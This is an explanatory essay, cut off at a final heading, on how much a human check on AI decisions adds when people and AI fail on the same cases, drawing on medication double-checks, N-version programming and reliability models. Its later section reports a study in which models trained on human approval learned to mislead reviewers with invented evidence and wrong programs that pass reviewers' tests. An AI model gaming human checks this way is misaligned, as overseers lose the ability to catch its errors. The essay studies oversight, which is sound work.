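# When people and AI make the same mistakes: how much a human check adds

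## What a second check is expected to add

In redundant review, a second person or machine checks a case that has already been decided, to catch errors in the first decision. Hospitals were doing this long before AI. A second nurse recalculates a dose before the injection, and in British breast screening a second specialist reads the same X-ray films. When an AI system makes the first decision, organisations often have a person check it, which regulators call human oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. In its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), human oversight means that at least one person actively monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The EDPS also warns against assuming that this person will always notice and fix errors.

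A more careful way to estimate the expected benefit of a second check is to multiply the error rate by the share of errors the checker misses. David U (2003) reprinted the simplest form of this calculation in *Double-Checking*, a column for hospital pharmacists. People find about 95% of the mistakes when they check someone else's work. So if a pharmacy makes a dispensing error 5% of the time and a colleague checks every item, 5% of those errors get through, and the error rate falls to 0.25%. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American patient-safety organisation, gives a similar calculation in *Independent Double Checks*, where an error rate of 1 in 10 falls to 1 in 200.

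The calculation is correct if the checker's 5% also holds for the mistakes that reach the checker. That assumption can be badly wrong when the mistakes come from an AI.

### Counting what gets through

A *shared error* is a case that both the AI and the human reviewer get wrong. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, put numbers on the idea with an imaginary hospital audit. Clinicians and a language model each diagnose the same 1,000 patients, neither sees the other's answer, and a reference standard (the evidence that settles which answers were right) decides. The cases then fall into four groups:

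| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 845 | 80 |
| **Model wrong** | 60 | 15 |

The *shared-error rate* is the share of all cases that are shared errors, here 1.5%. A more useful number is the *conditional miss rate*, the share of the AI's errors on which the reviewer also fails. The model got 75 cases wrong and the clinicians failed on 15 of those, so the rate is 20%. The clinicians were wrong on only 9.5% of all 1,000 cases, and on less than 9% of the 925 that the model got right. *Independence* would mean that the clinicians did no worse on the model's errors than on other cases. Both would then have been wrong on about 7 patients instead of 15.

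These quantities fit together in one identity:

uncaught AI errors = AI's error rate × conditional miss rate

In the audit, 7.5% × 20% = 1.5%. This identity follows from the definitions, so it requires no assumption about why the reviewer fails or whether the two judges influence each other. Problems arise when someone uses the reviewer's *average* miss rate as the last factor, usually because that is the number they have.

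In a larger invented example, an AI handles 100,000 cases and gets 500 wrong. Before launch, the designer plants wrong answers at random among the cases, and the reviewer misses 10% of them. If the AI's own errors were just as random, the reviewer would miss 50 and catch 450. But an AI that is right 99.5% of the time probably doesn't err at random. If its errors were mostly on blurred images and ambiguous records, and the reviewer missed 60% of the 500, then 300 would remain. The check would yield 200 corrections instead of 450, even though the designer measured the 10% honestly.

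The problem would also have been hard to spot from the average miss rate. The 500 cases are half a percent of the total, so even a 60% miss rate on them raises the overall rate by about a quarter of a percentage point.

Uncaught errors are also not the whole bill. A reviewer who can overrule the AI can overrule it when it is right, and replacing a correct output with a wrong one is a *wrongful change*. The *residual error* is what remains after review: the AI's uncaught errors plus any errors the reviewer introduced. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, wrote down the full quantity for specialists who read mammograms with a computer aid. With the vertical bar read as "given that", and in the terms used here, it is:

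P(final decision wrong) = P(AI wrong) × P(reviewer wrong | AI wrong) + P(AI right) × P(reviewer wrong | AI right)

The part before the plus sign is the identity above, and the part after it counts correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. When the AI is accurate, these wrongful changes deserve more attention than they tend to get, because correct outputs vastly outnumber wrong ones. In the example, a reviewer who wrongly changes just 0.2% of the 99,500 correct outputs adds 199 new errors. Together with the 300 uncaught errors that makes 499, so 100,000 reviews leave only one fewer error than the 500 the AI made alone. If the reviewer's misses had been independent of the AI's errors, the same rate of wrongful changes would have left 249 errors.

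The studies that ISMP lists suggest that a jump from 10% to 60% is plausible, because a check has no single miss rate. One source of the 95% figure is an experiment in which researchers put artificial errors into medication carts and sample orders, much like the planted answers above. When nurses double-checked treatment in a simulated case of sepsis, they caught every wrong vial but only 33% of the wrong doses. In another simulation, nurses with a checklist found 15% of wrong-patient errors, or 80% if the checklist prompted them to verify the patient's identity. These studies all concern people checking people, so they give no miss rate for people checking AI, but they do show how much the rate depends on the kind of error.

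### Three ways to arrange the check

The person and the AI can judge each case separately before someone compares their results. Medication safety guidance has long recommended this for pairs of people. In the poster *Independent double checks*, WA Health, the health department of Western Australia, asks the two checkers to work alone and apart before comparing results. "Independent" here means that they work separately, which does not guarantee independence in the statistical sense used above, because two people in separate rooms can still misread the same badly printed label. As Strigini and colleagues point out, working apart guarantees only that neither judge's answer on a given case affects the other's. If some cases are harder than others for both judges, their failures will still coincide more often than multiplying their failure rates would predict.

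Comparing two judges' answers shows where they disagree, but not who is right. Someone has to settle each disagreement, and Amoei and colleagues would send it to another clinician who judges independently. Comparison misses an error when both judges give the same wrong answer, which always happens on a yes/no question if both are wrong. Where many answers are possible, as in diagnosis, two wrong answers may differ, and the disagreement still prompts another review.

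In a second arrangement, the person reviews the AI's visible answer. This saves the reviewer from starting from nothing, but the answer may influence the review. The mammogram aid that Strigini and colleagues studied marks suspicious features on a copy of the film. A specialist can read the film alone, then look at the marks and reconsider, or look at both together from the start. Reading the film alone first better protects the specialist's own judgement, but the researchers doubted that instructions alone would keep people to that order. Unless the set-up enforced it, specialists might begin using the marks from the start, perhaps without noticing.

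The AI can also check the person. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues for this in laboratory safety. He is responding to a benchmark whose makers had judged current models unsafe because they recognised too few hazards, and he argues that a mediocre model can still be a good second checker. If a researcher spots 80% of hazards and the model spots 70%, he calculates that both miss 20% × 30% = 6%. If the researcher is tired on a night shift and spots only half, both miss 15%, compared with the 50% the researcher would miss alone.

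This calculation repeats the pharmacist's multiplication, using the AI's average miss rate in place of its miss rate on the hazards the person overlooked. Radpour says that the benefit depends on the two failing in different ways, and he expects them to because a model doesn't get tired or develop tunnel vision. But he calculates his figures as if the failures were fully independent. With the same 80% and 70%, the joint miss rate could be as high as 20% if the model overlooked every hazard that the researcher overlooked, in which case the model would add nothing. Fatigue is a good reason to expect different failures when a person's attention lapses, but a much weaker one when the hazard is obscure to begin with.

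If the model checks the clinicians in the hospital audit instead of the other way round, it misses the same 15 shared errors. These are about 16% of the clinicians' 95 errors, compared with the model's overall error rate of 7.5%. An AI can also go along with the person it is checking. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of ways for clinicians and an AI to work together on diagnosis. According to Amoei and colleagues, in a later analysis of 58 sampled cases, the model repeated all of the clinician's listed diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second and in 3% when it answered first. The sample is small and the analysis was not planned in advance, but the difference is very large.

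### Why a reviewer fails on the AI's errors

A reviewer may miss an AI's error because the case is hard for both, because the AI's answer sways the reviewer, or because the reviewer has stopped paying close attention. Attention can fall when errors are rare, since someone who has approved hundreds of correct outputs in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

A distinction from medication checking is useful for cases that are hard for both people and AI, which are the main subject here. Some errors come from one person's thinking, such as a slip in mental arithmetic, and a colleague who redoes the sum will rarely make the same slip. Others come from the task, such as a screen that barely shows the decimal point, and these can mislead the second person too. In an example from David U's column, a pharmacist correctly calculated an infant's dose of interferon as 0.068 mL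 but typed 0.68. A second pharmacist independently redid the calculation and also got 0.068, but he misread the figure on the screen as 0.068 because he expected to see that number.

A second check has some value when errors are random slips, even if the second checker is just like the first. When errors come from the case itself, a second checker is useful if they find different cases difficult. Strigini and colleagues call this benefit diversity. They add that an aid especially good on the cancers readers find hardest could be very useful, even if it did much worse on most others.

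People and language models seem to share some difficulties. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, gathered human judgements on 3,957 items, from fact-checking to spotting deceptive behaviour by an AI. Committees of three people, working without AI help, were wrong on 37.5% of all items but on 63.3% of those that the model Sonnet got wrong (the conditional miss rate). Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found something similar with a different model. The AI was wrong on roughly 31% of their test items, but it was wrong while people were right on only 8.9% of all items.

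Neither result applies directly to an AI that errs on one case in 200, because both groups deliberately chose tasks with plenty of room for error. Faulty answer keys may also inflate the overlap. Shi and colleagues accepted datasets whose labels were at least 90% accurate, and when a label is wrong, a correct answer from both a person and a model counts as a shared error. Even so, the participants in these comparisons had not seen the AI's answer, so it cannot have influenced them.

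In ordinary use, the reviewer has often seen the AI's answer, which makes it easy to confuse errors caused by the AI's influence with errors the reviewer would have made anyway. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found in *Human-AI Complementarity* that fact-checkers can come to rely too heavily on an AI when they see its labels and explanations. Every error a reviewer accepts for that reason counts as a shared error, just like one the reviewer would have made alone. Strigini and colleagues note that readers may fail far more often after the machine fails than after it succeeds even if the machine has no effect on them, because both tend to succeed on easy cases and fail on difficult ones.

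The difference determines whether hiding the AI's answer from the reviewer would help. If the reviewer would have got all 300 of the missed cases wrong without seeing the AI's answer, hiding it achieves nothing, and the check needs somebody with different skills or evidence. If the reviewer would have got only 60 wrong alone, hiding the answer until the reviewer has decided could expose the other 240 errors. The reviewer misses 300 errors in both situations, so designers can't tell them apart without knowing what the reviewer would have said alone. This is why Amoei and colleagues want the clinician's diagnosis recorded before the model's answer appears.

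## Why separately made checkers fail on the same cases

Software engineers ran into the problem of shared difficulty decades ago, when they tried to make software more reliable by writing several versions of the same program. Programs that run separately can't affect each other, so when they fail on the same inputs, the cause must be the task or how people wrote the programs.

In N-version programming, a technique that dates from 1978, several people or teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. A computer then runs every version on each input and uses the output that most of them agree on. The method appeals because, as in the pharmacy, the failure rates multiply if failures are independent. If each version fails on one input in 1,000, any two versions would then fail together on one input in a million.

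By the mid-1980s, some safety systems relied on separately written programs. The Airbus A310 used two in the system that controls the flaps and slats on its wings, and Swedish State Railways had signals around Gothenburg that turned red if two programs disagreed. Knight and Leveson (1986) mention both systems in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They suspected that people who solve a difficult problem separately still tend to make the same mistakes, which nobody had properly tested.

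### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The two researchers asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write part of a simple anti-missile system. Each program reads radar echoes as points on a plane and checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. It uses the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Nine programs came from Virginia and 18 from Irvine.

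All the students worked from one specification, which the researchers had revised after problems in an earlier experiment. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other and took questions by email. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The tests were different for each program, because a common set might have filtered out the same faults from all of them.

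The researchers ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Each program produced 241 results per input, and a discrepancy in any of them counted as a failure. Each input represented an unusual radar event, so if such events happen every ten minutes, a million inputs amount to about twenty years of use.

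Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed, and even the worst was right on 99%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, we would expect shared failures on about 127 inputs, a figure that Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* also gives. Knight and Leveson calculated a z-statistic of 100.51, so the count was about 100 standard deviations above what independence predicts. A z-statistic of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

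The overlap varied widely from pair to pair. Program 20, from Irvine, failed on 936 of the million inputs. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323, and program 20 failed on all of those too. So if program 20 had been the check on program 8, its conditional miss rate would have been 100%, even though it was right more than 99.9% of the time. But program 24 failed on 260 inputs, and no program from Virginia failed on any of them.

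About half of the 45 faults the researchers found involved two or more programs. One shared fault was in testing whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one point between the directions to the other two. The points are on a line if that angle is zero, with the other two in the same direction, or 180 degrees, with them on opposite sides. More than one programmer checked for zero and forgot about 180. This caused one of the affected programs to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed in all 37 cases where the second did.

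Four programmers made a different mistake by comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but computers round numbers, and in borderline cases the rounding gave the wrong answer.

Knight and Leveson believed these mistakes came from gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis rather than from the specification. Being taught in the same place doesn't explain them either, since all the common faults in the preliminary analysis appeared at both universities. The programmer with the most experience of similar systems also shared several faults with others. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had been hardest.

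This fits the idea that some parts of a problem are harder for nearly everyone. As another possible explanation, the researchers suggested that compilers and tests may catch one-off slips more easily than common misconceptions, so shared faults would make up more of what is left after testing.

### The dispute over the experiment

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and from his former students. Around 1990, Knight and Leveson quoted and answered the objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

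Avizienis thought the students had worked too casually, and conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in one of UCLA's own experiments, though they allowed that the inputs there may have been deliberately difficult. The results of a NASA project are more convincing. Teams at four universities wrote 20 programs using a method closely related to UCLA's. A group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, tested the hypothesis that these programs failed independently and also rejected it.

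The critics also had their own result, from a UCLA experiment with six programs in six languages. Among the 82 faults that the programmers removed before acceptance, there was only one identical pair. But this count doesn't measure how often programs fail together. In the 1986 experiment, faults that looked unrelated sometimes made programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson say the UCLA papers contain no test of independence.

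Each side also accused the other of leaving too little room for variety. The critics pointed out that the anti-missile specification was only six pages long. Knight and Leveson answered that it was short because it gave no advice on how to solve the problem, whereas UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms.

The critics considered 200 acceptance tests far too few. The experimenters replied that the students had already tested their own programs and that the 200 tests were only a screen. In a separate study of eight programs, Timothy Shimeall and Leveson had found that extensive testing was unlikely to uncover the faults behind coincident failures. This may be because the people who design the tests share the programmers' blind spots.

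Another objection came from Mark Joseph, a former student of Avizienis, who argued that an N-version system produces a wrong result only when several versions make *similar* errors, because different errors cause a disagreement that shows something is wrong. Knight and Leveson countered that a system has also failed if it gives no answer when one is needed, and a later recount, with voting on each output separately, gave identical results. Joseph's objection matters more for human review than it did for missiles, because an office or a hospital, unlike a missile system, often has time to look into a disagreement.

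The researchers tested N-version programming on one small problem with student programmers, and said the result might not extend to other programs. They never claimed the method was useless. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2005 experiment by Cai and others found far fewer coincident failures when the programmers had better training and a stable specification. So critics of the original experiment were probably right that the amount of overlap depends on how people do the work. But that experiment is still enough to show that working separately doesn't guarantee independent failures.

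### How uneven difficulty produces shared failures

In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a mathematical explanation of why separately written programs fail on the same cases. It assumes only that some cases are harder than others, and applies even when the programmers never communicate or copy each other's work. The argument works just as well for human reviewers, so the steps below use "checker" for both programs and people.

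Each case that might come up has a difficulty, *d*, which is the probability that a checker of a given kind fails on it. For programs, each case is an input, and *d* is the share of all the programs people might have written that would fail on it. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that a program that fails on an input will fail on it every time, so the randomness comes from which program you have and which inputs turn up. A person's performance may also vary from day to day.

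Now pick two checkers of the same kind at random and let them work separately.

1. On a single case with difficulty *d*, each fails with probability *d*. Neither affects the other, so both fail with probability *d* × *d* = *d*².
2. Over all cases, one checker fails with a probability equal to the mean of *d*, which we can call *m*. Both fail with a probability equal to the mean of *d*².
3. The variance of *d* is the mean of (*d* − *m*)². Multiplying out the square gives the mean of *d*² − 2*m* × *d* + *m*², and since the mean of *d* is *m*, this comes to the mean of *d*² minus *m*².
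4. Moving *m*² to the other side gives the result:

P(both fail) = *m*² + variance of *d*

Multiplying the two average failure rates, as the pharmacist did, gives *m*². A variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every case is equally hard. So two checkers of the same kind will, on average, fail together more often than independence predicts, even though step 1 assumed they fail independently on each case.

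Suppose 90% of cases are easy and a reviewer fails on 1% of them, while the other 10% are hard and the reviewer fails on 41%. Overall, the reviewer fails on 5% of cases, the same rate as the pharmacy colleague in the earlier example. If two such reviewers work separately, the chance that both fail on a case is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41², or 1.69%. Multiplying the two reviewers' average failure rates gives only 0.25%. The remaining 1.44% is the variance in the failure rate across cases.

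Dividing the result by *m* turns it into a conditional miss rate:

conditional miss rate = *m* + variance of *d* ÷ *m*

With these numbers, the second reviewer misses 5% + 28.8% = 33.8% of the first reviewer's errors, but only 5% of cases overall. This happens because hard cases make up 10% of the work but 82% of the first reviewer's errors, so anyone asked to catch those errors is checking mostly hard cases.

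The formula gives an average over all the pairs you might draw. A particular pair can do much better or much worse, as programs 24 and 8 did in the 1986 experiment. The formula also assumes that the checkers work separately, so if one sees the other's answer, any influence is in addition to what the formula predicts.

### Two different kinds of checker

A person and an AI come from different pools, and what is hard for one may be easy for the other. In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to allow for such differences. They were thinking of programs that teams had written by deliberately different methods, such as in different programming languages.

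Each case now has two difficulties, *a* for checkers of kind A and *b* for checkers of kind B. On a single case both fail with probability *a* × *b*, so over all cases they both fail with a probability equal to the mean of *a* × *b*. Call the two average failure rates *m*A and *m*B. The covariance of *a* and *b* is the mean of (*a* − *m*A) × (*b* − *m*B), which multiplies out to the mean of *a* × *b* minus *m*A × *m*B. Therefore:

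P(both fail) = *m*A × *m*B + covariance of *a* and *b*

If A and B are the same kind, *a* and *b* are equal, so the covariance becomes the variance and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's. But a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. It is positive when the same cases tend to be hard for both kinds, and negative when cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other.

Now suppose the second reviewer is of a different kind. This reviewer also fails on 41% of a hard tenth of the cases and 1% of the rest, but the hard tenth is a different one. Each reviewer still fails on 5% of cases overall.

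| Two reviewers who each fail on 5% of cases | Both fail | Share of the first reviewer's errors that the second misses |
|---|---|---|
| Same cases hard for both | 1.69% | 33.8% |
| Independent failures | 0.25% | 5% |
| Different cases hard for each | 0.09% | 1.8% |

The individual error rates are the same in every row, so you can't use them to tell the pairs apart. A less accurate reviewer can even be the better check. A reviewer with a 10% chance of failing on each case has a covariance of zero with everyone and misses 10% of the first reviewer's errors, far less than 33.8%, but might also make more wrongful changes.

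The formula assumes that the clinicians and the model fail independently on each individual patient. Under that assumption, the covariance in the previous section's invented hospital audit was about 0.8 percentage points. The covariance was also positive in the data that Shi and colleagues collected.

Neither model predicts whether, on a new task, people and AI will fail together more often than they would if their errors were independent, so someone has to measure which cases each gets wrong.

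### Common causes in hardware

When one event disables several supposedly separate parts of a physical system, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Two pumps may share a power supply, or the same technician may have set both up wrongly. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triple-redundant system. They wrote that hardware designers look for ways everything could fail at once and change the design, rather than relying on duplicates to eliminate such problems.

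A common way to put a number on this is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fixed share of each channel's failures, called β (beta), comes from causes that strike all the channels at once. The rest of the failures are independent. If each of two channels fails with probability *q*, then:

P(both fail) ≈ β × *q* + ((1 − β) × *q*)²

Suppose each channel fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and β is 10%. Common causes then make both channels fail on 1 demand in 10,000. The chance that both fail for separate reasons is 0.0009², or less than one in a million, which adds little to the total. If all failures were independent, both channels would fail together on 1 demand in a million. The rate with common causes is about 100 times higher, even though 90% of each channel's failures have nothing to do with the other channel.

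When failures are rare, β is roughly the conditional miss rate, so the second channel fails in about a tenth of the cases in which the first one does. β also sets a floor on the chance that every channel fails. Adding a third identical channel would leave that chance at almost exactly 1 in 10,000, because common causes would make the third channel fail too.

The beta-factor model in effect assumes that a few cases defeat every checker and all the rest are equally easy. That is an extreme pattern, and human reviewers are probably less uniform. In the earlier example, where hard cases had a difficulty of 41%, a third reviewer of the same kind would still catch about 59% of the errors that the first two both missed. Under the beta-factor model, the third reviewer would catch almost none of them. Anyone considering another reviewer with the same training would therefore benefit from knowing which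 is closer to the truth. A fixed β is also a simplification, because common-cause failures may become a larger share of the total as engineers remove the ordinary ones.

Another way to address this problem is to add channels that work differently, which Littlewood and colleagues call functional diversity. For example, aircraft can carry instruments that use different physical principles to estimate speed or altitude.

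### The same experiment with programs written by AI

AI has made it easy to write a program many times, so researchers have started to repeat the old experiments. The closest repeat is *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026). They gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents, which are language models with software that lets them write and run programs on their own. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages in 69 combinations, and 48 of the resulting programs passed 200 acceptance tests. They then ran these 48 programs on a million random inputs, as in the original experiment.

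The agents' programs were often better than the students'. Of the 48, 27 never failed, and no OpenAI Codex program that passed the acceptance tests ever failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if their failures were independent. Using different programming languages often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

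Most of this came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points, but many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. If the points are nearly in a line, the circle through them can be enormous, even though a much smaller one would contain them. Ron and colleagues also traced a smaller group of failures to an ambiguity about angles in the specification, but the circle mistake looks more like the shared misconceptions of 1986. The "programmers" here had learned from overlapping collections of text and code, which may be why so many made the same mistake.

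Voting still helped. The researchers tried every possible group of three programs and let the majority decide. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. They consider this strong evidence for the technique. But one program failed 10,469 times, which is more than half of the single-program total. Without it the average would be about 173, so the improvement over the other 47 programs was much smaller. No group failed more than 419 times, so voting did compensate for the one bad program, but it couldn't help on inputs where at least two of the three programs were wrong.

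Results from a wider range of problems are similar. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. When five programs voted, the share of problems solved completely rose from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the expected gain. The expected gain is calculated as if every test were equally hard, so some or all of the shortfall may come from the differences in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. Changing the prompt made little difference. The researchers read some of the faulty programs and found that different patterns of failure often came from the same underlying mistake.

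These experiments compare AI with AI. Almeida and colleagues paired programs written by people with programs written by models, which is closer to a person checking an AI. The human programs were submitted to an online programming contest before language models were in common use, and the model programs came from 14 models. A pair failed a test only if both programs failed it.

On a problem about factorials, the researchers selected programs so that the average failure rate was 1 in 100,000. Their figures can be restated as conditional miss rates. When one human program failed, a second human program also failed about 1 time in 212. For two model programs it was about 1 time in 119, and for one of each it was 1 in 407. The mixed pairs did best, but independence would have meant 1 in 100,000. (All these rates are low partly because many of the programs never failed at all, so they caught every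 error they met.)

On a different problem, human and model programs tended to fail different tests. About 43% of the human programs failed on each of 3,725 tests, compared with about 2.5% of the programs from commercial models. For some groups of programs, mixed pairs failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent, which is the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller had allowed for. But the most striking figures came from pairing human programs with programs from weak models, and Almeida and colleagues warn that these figures are misleading because nearly all of the pair's reliability came from the human program.

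People and models sometimes fail on very different cases, which is encouraging, but this evidence comes from three small contest problems with clear right answers. The calculation also counts a pair as successful whenever either program is right, so it leaves out the work of settling disagreements between them.

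## Why review may catch a smaller share as AI errors become rare

When an AI makes fewer mistakes, its reviewer has fewer to find, and those that remain may be the ones reviewers are worst at finding. An invented example with two kinds of case shows how this can happen.

Suppose 99% of cases are easy for people and 1% are hard. A reviewer misses 5% of the AI's errors on easy cases and 60% on hard ones. At first, the AI gets 2% of the easy cases and 40% of the hard ones wrong. Its developers then cut the error rate on easy cases to 0.01% but make no progress on the hard ones, and the reviewer's miss rates don't change.

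In 100,000 cases, the original AI makes 1,980 errors on easy cases and 400 on hard ones. The reviewer catches 1,881 of the errors on easy cases and 160 of those on hard cases, or 86% of all errors. The improved AI makes about 10 errors on easy cases and the same 400 on hard ones. The reviewer now catches about 9 errors on easy cases and 160 on hard ones, or 41% of all errors.

| Per 100,000 cases | AI errors | Caught | Share caught | Reviews per error caught |
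|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI | 2,380 | 2,041 | 86% | 49 |
| AI improved on easy cases only | 410 | 169 | 41% | about 590 |
| AI improved equally on both | 410 | 352 | 86% | about 285 |

An organisation would probably notice that it now pays for 590 reviews to catch one error, up from 49. Much of that rise comes from the AI making about a sixth as many errors. Even a reviewer who still caught 86% of them would need about 285 reviews to catch one. The errors are also harder to find, which roughly doubles that number.

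The final results do improve, since 240 errors get past the reviewer instead of 339. But someone who had found that the reviewer caught 86% of the original AI's errors, and assumed that rate still held, would expect only 58 to get past.

Wrongful changes further reduce the benefit of review. At the 0.2% rate from the first section, they add about 195 errors with the original AI, far fewer than the 2,041 the reviewer catches. With the improved AI, they add 199, more than the 169 the reviewer catches.

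### The condition behind the fall

Reviewers don't necessarily catch a smaller share of AI errors as those errors become rarer. If the AI's error rate falls by the same factor on easy and hard cases, the reviewer still catches 86% of errors, however rare they become. If the error rate falls only on hard cases, from 40% to 4%, the share caught rises to 94%. The share falls only when the AI improves faster on cases that are easy for people. For that to happen, the covariance described in the previous section must fall more slowly than the AI's error rate, or not fall at all.

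So the question is whether anything in the way developers build and test AI pushes progress in that direction. Several things could.

### Testing finds the easy errors first

Developers can only fix errors they know about, and they often know about an error because a person noticed it. Suppose a reviewer checks all 100,000 of the original AI's answers, and the developers fix every error the reviewer catches and no others. That leaves 339 errors, of which 240 are on hard cases. A new reviewer of the same ability would catch 56% of those 339. After another round of fixes, 149 errors would remain, and the next reviewer would catch only 42% of them. The catch rate falls because each round removes mostly the errors that are easier to see, even though nobody is trying to make errors harder to see. It would fall faster if reviewers tended to overlook the same individual cases.

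Popov and Littlewood (2004) worked through an extreme version of this for pairs of programs in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*. In back-to-back testing, engineers run both programs on the same inputs and investigate only when the outputs differ. If the two programs always give the same wrong answer when both fail, the tests never reveal a shared failure. Each fix corrects one program on an input the other already handled correctly. Both programs get more reliable, but the pair doesn't improve at all, because the loss of diversity cancels the gain. An AI could end up in much the same position if its developers rely on people to find its errors and its users rely on similar people to review it.

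Even with a perfect way of recognising failures, sharing the tests has a cost. Suppose every version of a program starts with the same fault, and half of all possible test suites would expose it. If two programs go through separately chosen suites, the fault survives in both a quarter of the time. If they go through the same suite, it survives in both half the time. In general, for two tested programs of the same kind and a given case:

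P(both fail on the case) = *z*² + variance of the failure probability across test suites

Here *z* is the average chance that a tested program fails on that case. The variance term means that the programs' failures are not independent even on a single case, whereas Eckhardt and Lee's model assumed they were. A reviewer and an AI that learned from the same past cases might similarly share the gaps in those cases.

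This is theory about software, and it doesn't show that testing always concentrates failures on the hard cases. Popov and Littlewood say testing could instead even out the differences in difficulty, and they leave open when it would. They also don't advise against shared tests in general. If tests take a lot of effort to write but little to run, running all of them on both programs can make the pair more reliable, even though it makes the two programs less diverse.

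### Learning from people's labels

Many AI systems learn from examples that people have labelled. A model that learns from thousands of labels can mostly average out annotators' random mistakes, because these form no pattern, but it learns the mistakes that annotators all tend to make, such as confusing one condition with another. Training would then remove the kind of error that a second person would catch and keep the kind that a second person would repeat. Popov and Littlewood suggest something similar for software, where a wrong instruction sent to every team would act like a shared test that creates failures instead of removing them.

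This argument rests on how training works rather than on measurements, and it depends on where the labels come from. A model trained on biopsy results is unlikely to copy radiologists' mistakes about which lumps are harmless. It could still repeat their mistakes about which patients to send for a biopsy, because the patients they wrongly sent home have no biopsy result to learn from.

Answer keys can have the same effect. Suppose the experts who wrote a 100-question test shared a misconception that made the key wrong on two questions. A model that answers everything correctly scores 98, while a model with the same misconception can score 100. Two points would rarely have decided which version the developers kept when models were scoring around 60, but they could when every version scores above 97. So this pressure towards human mistakes may get stronger as the AI gets better.

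Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured what happens when a language model's answers serve as the answer key. Each model acting as a judge marked other models' answers against its own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They underrated more accurate models because they marked down correct answers to questions they had got wrong. An answer key written by fallible people should distort scores in much the same way.

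### Learning from people's approval

Training on approval could have a stronger effect than training on labels, because it can directly reward an AI for errors that people don't notice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, and a second model learns to predict their judgements. Further training then steers the first model towards outputs that the second scores highly, which include wrong answers that look right.

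Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model for human approval makes its errors harder to catch. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They trained the first on human judgements, trying some from the same task and some from general chatbot use. To imitate human approval for the second, they rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

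Reviewers then judged the outputs from before and after the training, with three minutes for each question or ten for each program. They didn't know which version they were looking at.

| Share of wrong outputs that reviewers accepted | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, judgements from the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Answers, judgements from general chatbot use | 46.7% | 70.2% |
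| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These are conditional miss rates, and they rose by about 18 to 24 percentage points while the models barely became more accurate. The comparison covers only questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after, so a shift towards harder cases can't explain the rise. The errors became more convincing, unlike in the two-class example, where the reviewer misses more because the mix of cases changes.

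The reviewers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, but the wrong programs now often passed every test they wrote. These programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. On the questions, the later model invented more persuasive evidence and stuck to one line of argument, whereas the earlier version had sometimes started by defending one answer and finished by defending the other.

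When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled reviewers far less often. This suggests that the problem was the reward, not reinforcement learning in general. The experiment shows that an AI can get better at passing a human check without getting better at the task. But its miss rates shouldn't be applied to current systems, because the models had 7 billion parameters, small even for 2024, and the reviewers were short of time.

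### Models are becoming more like each other

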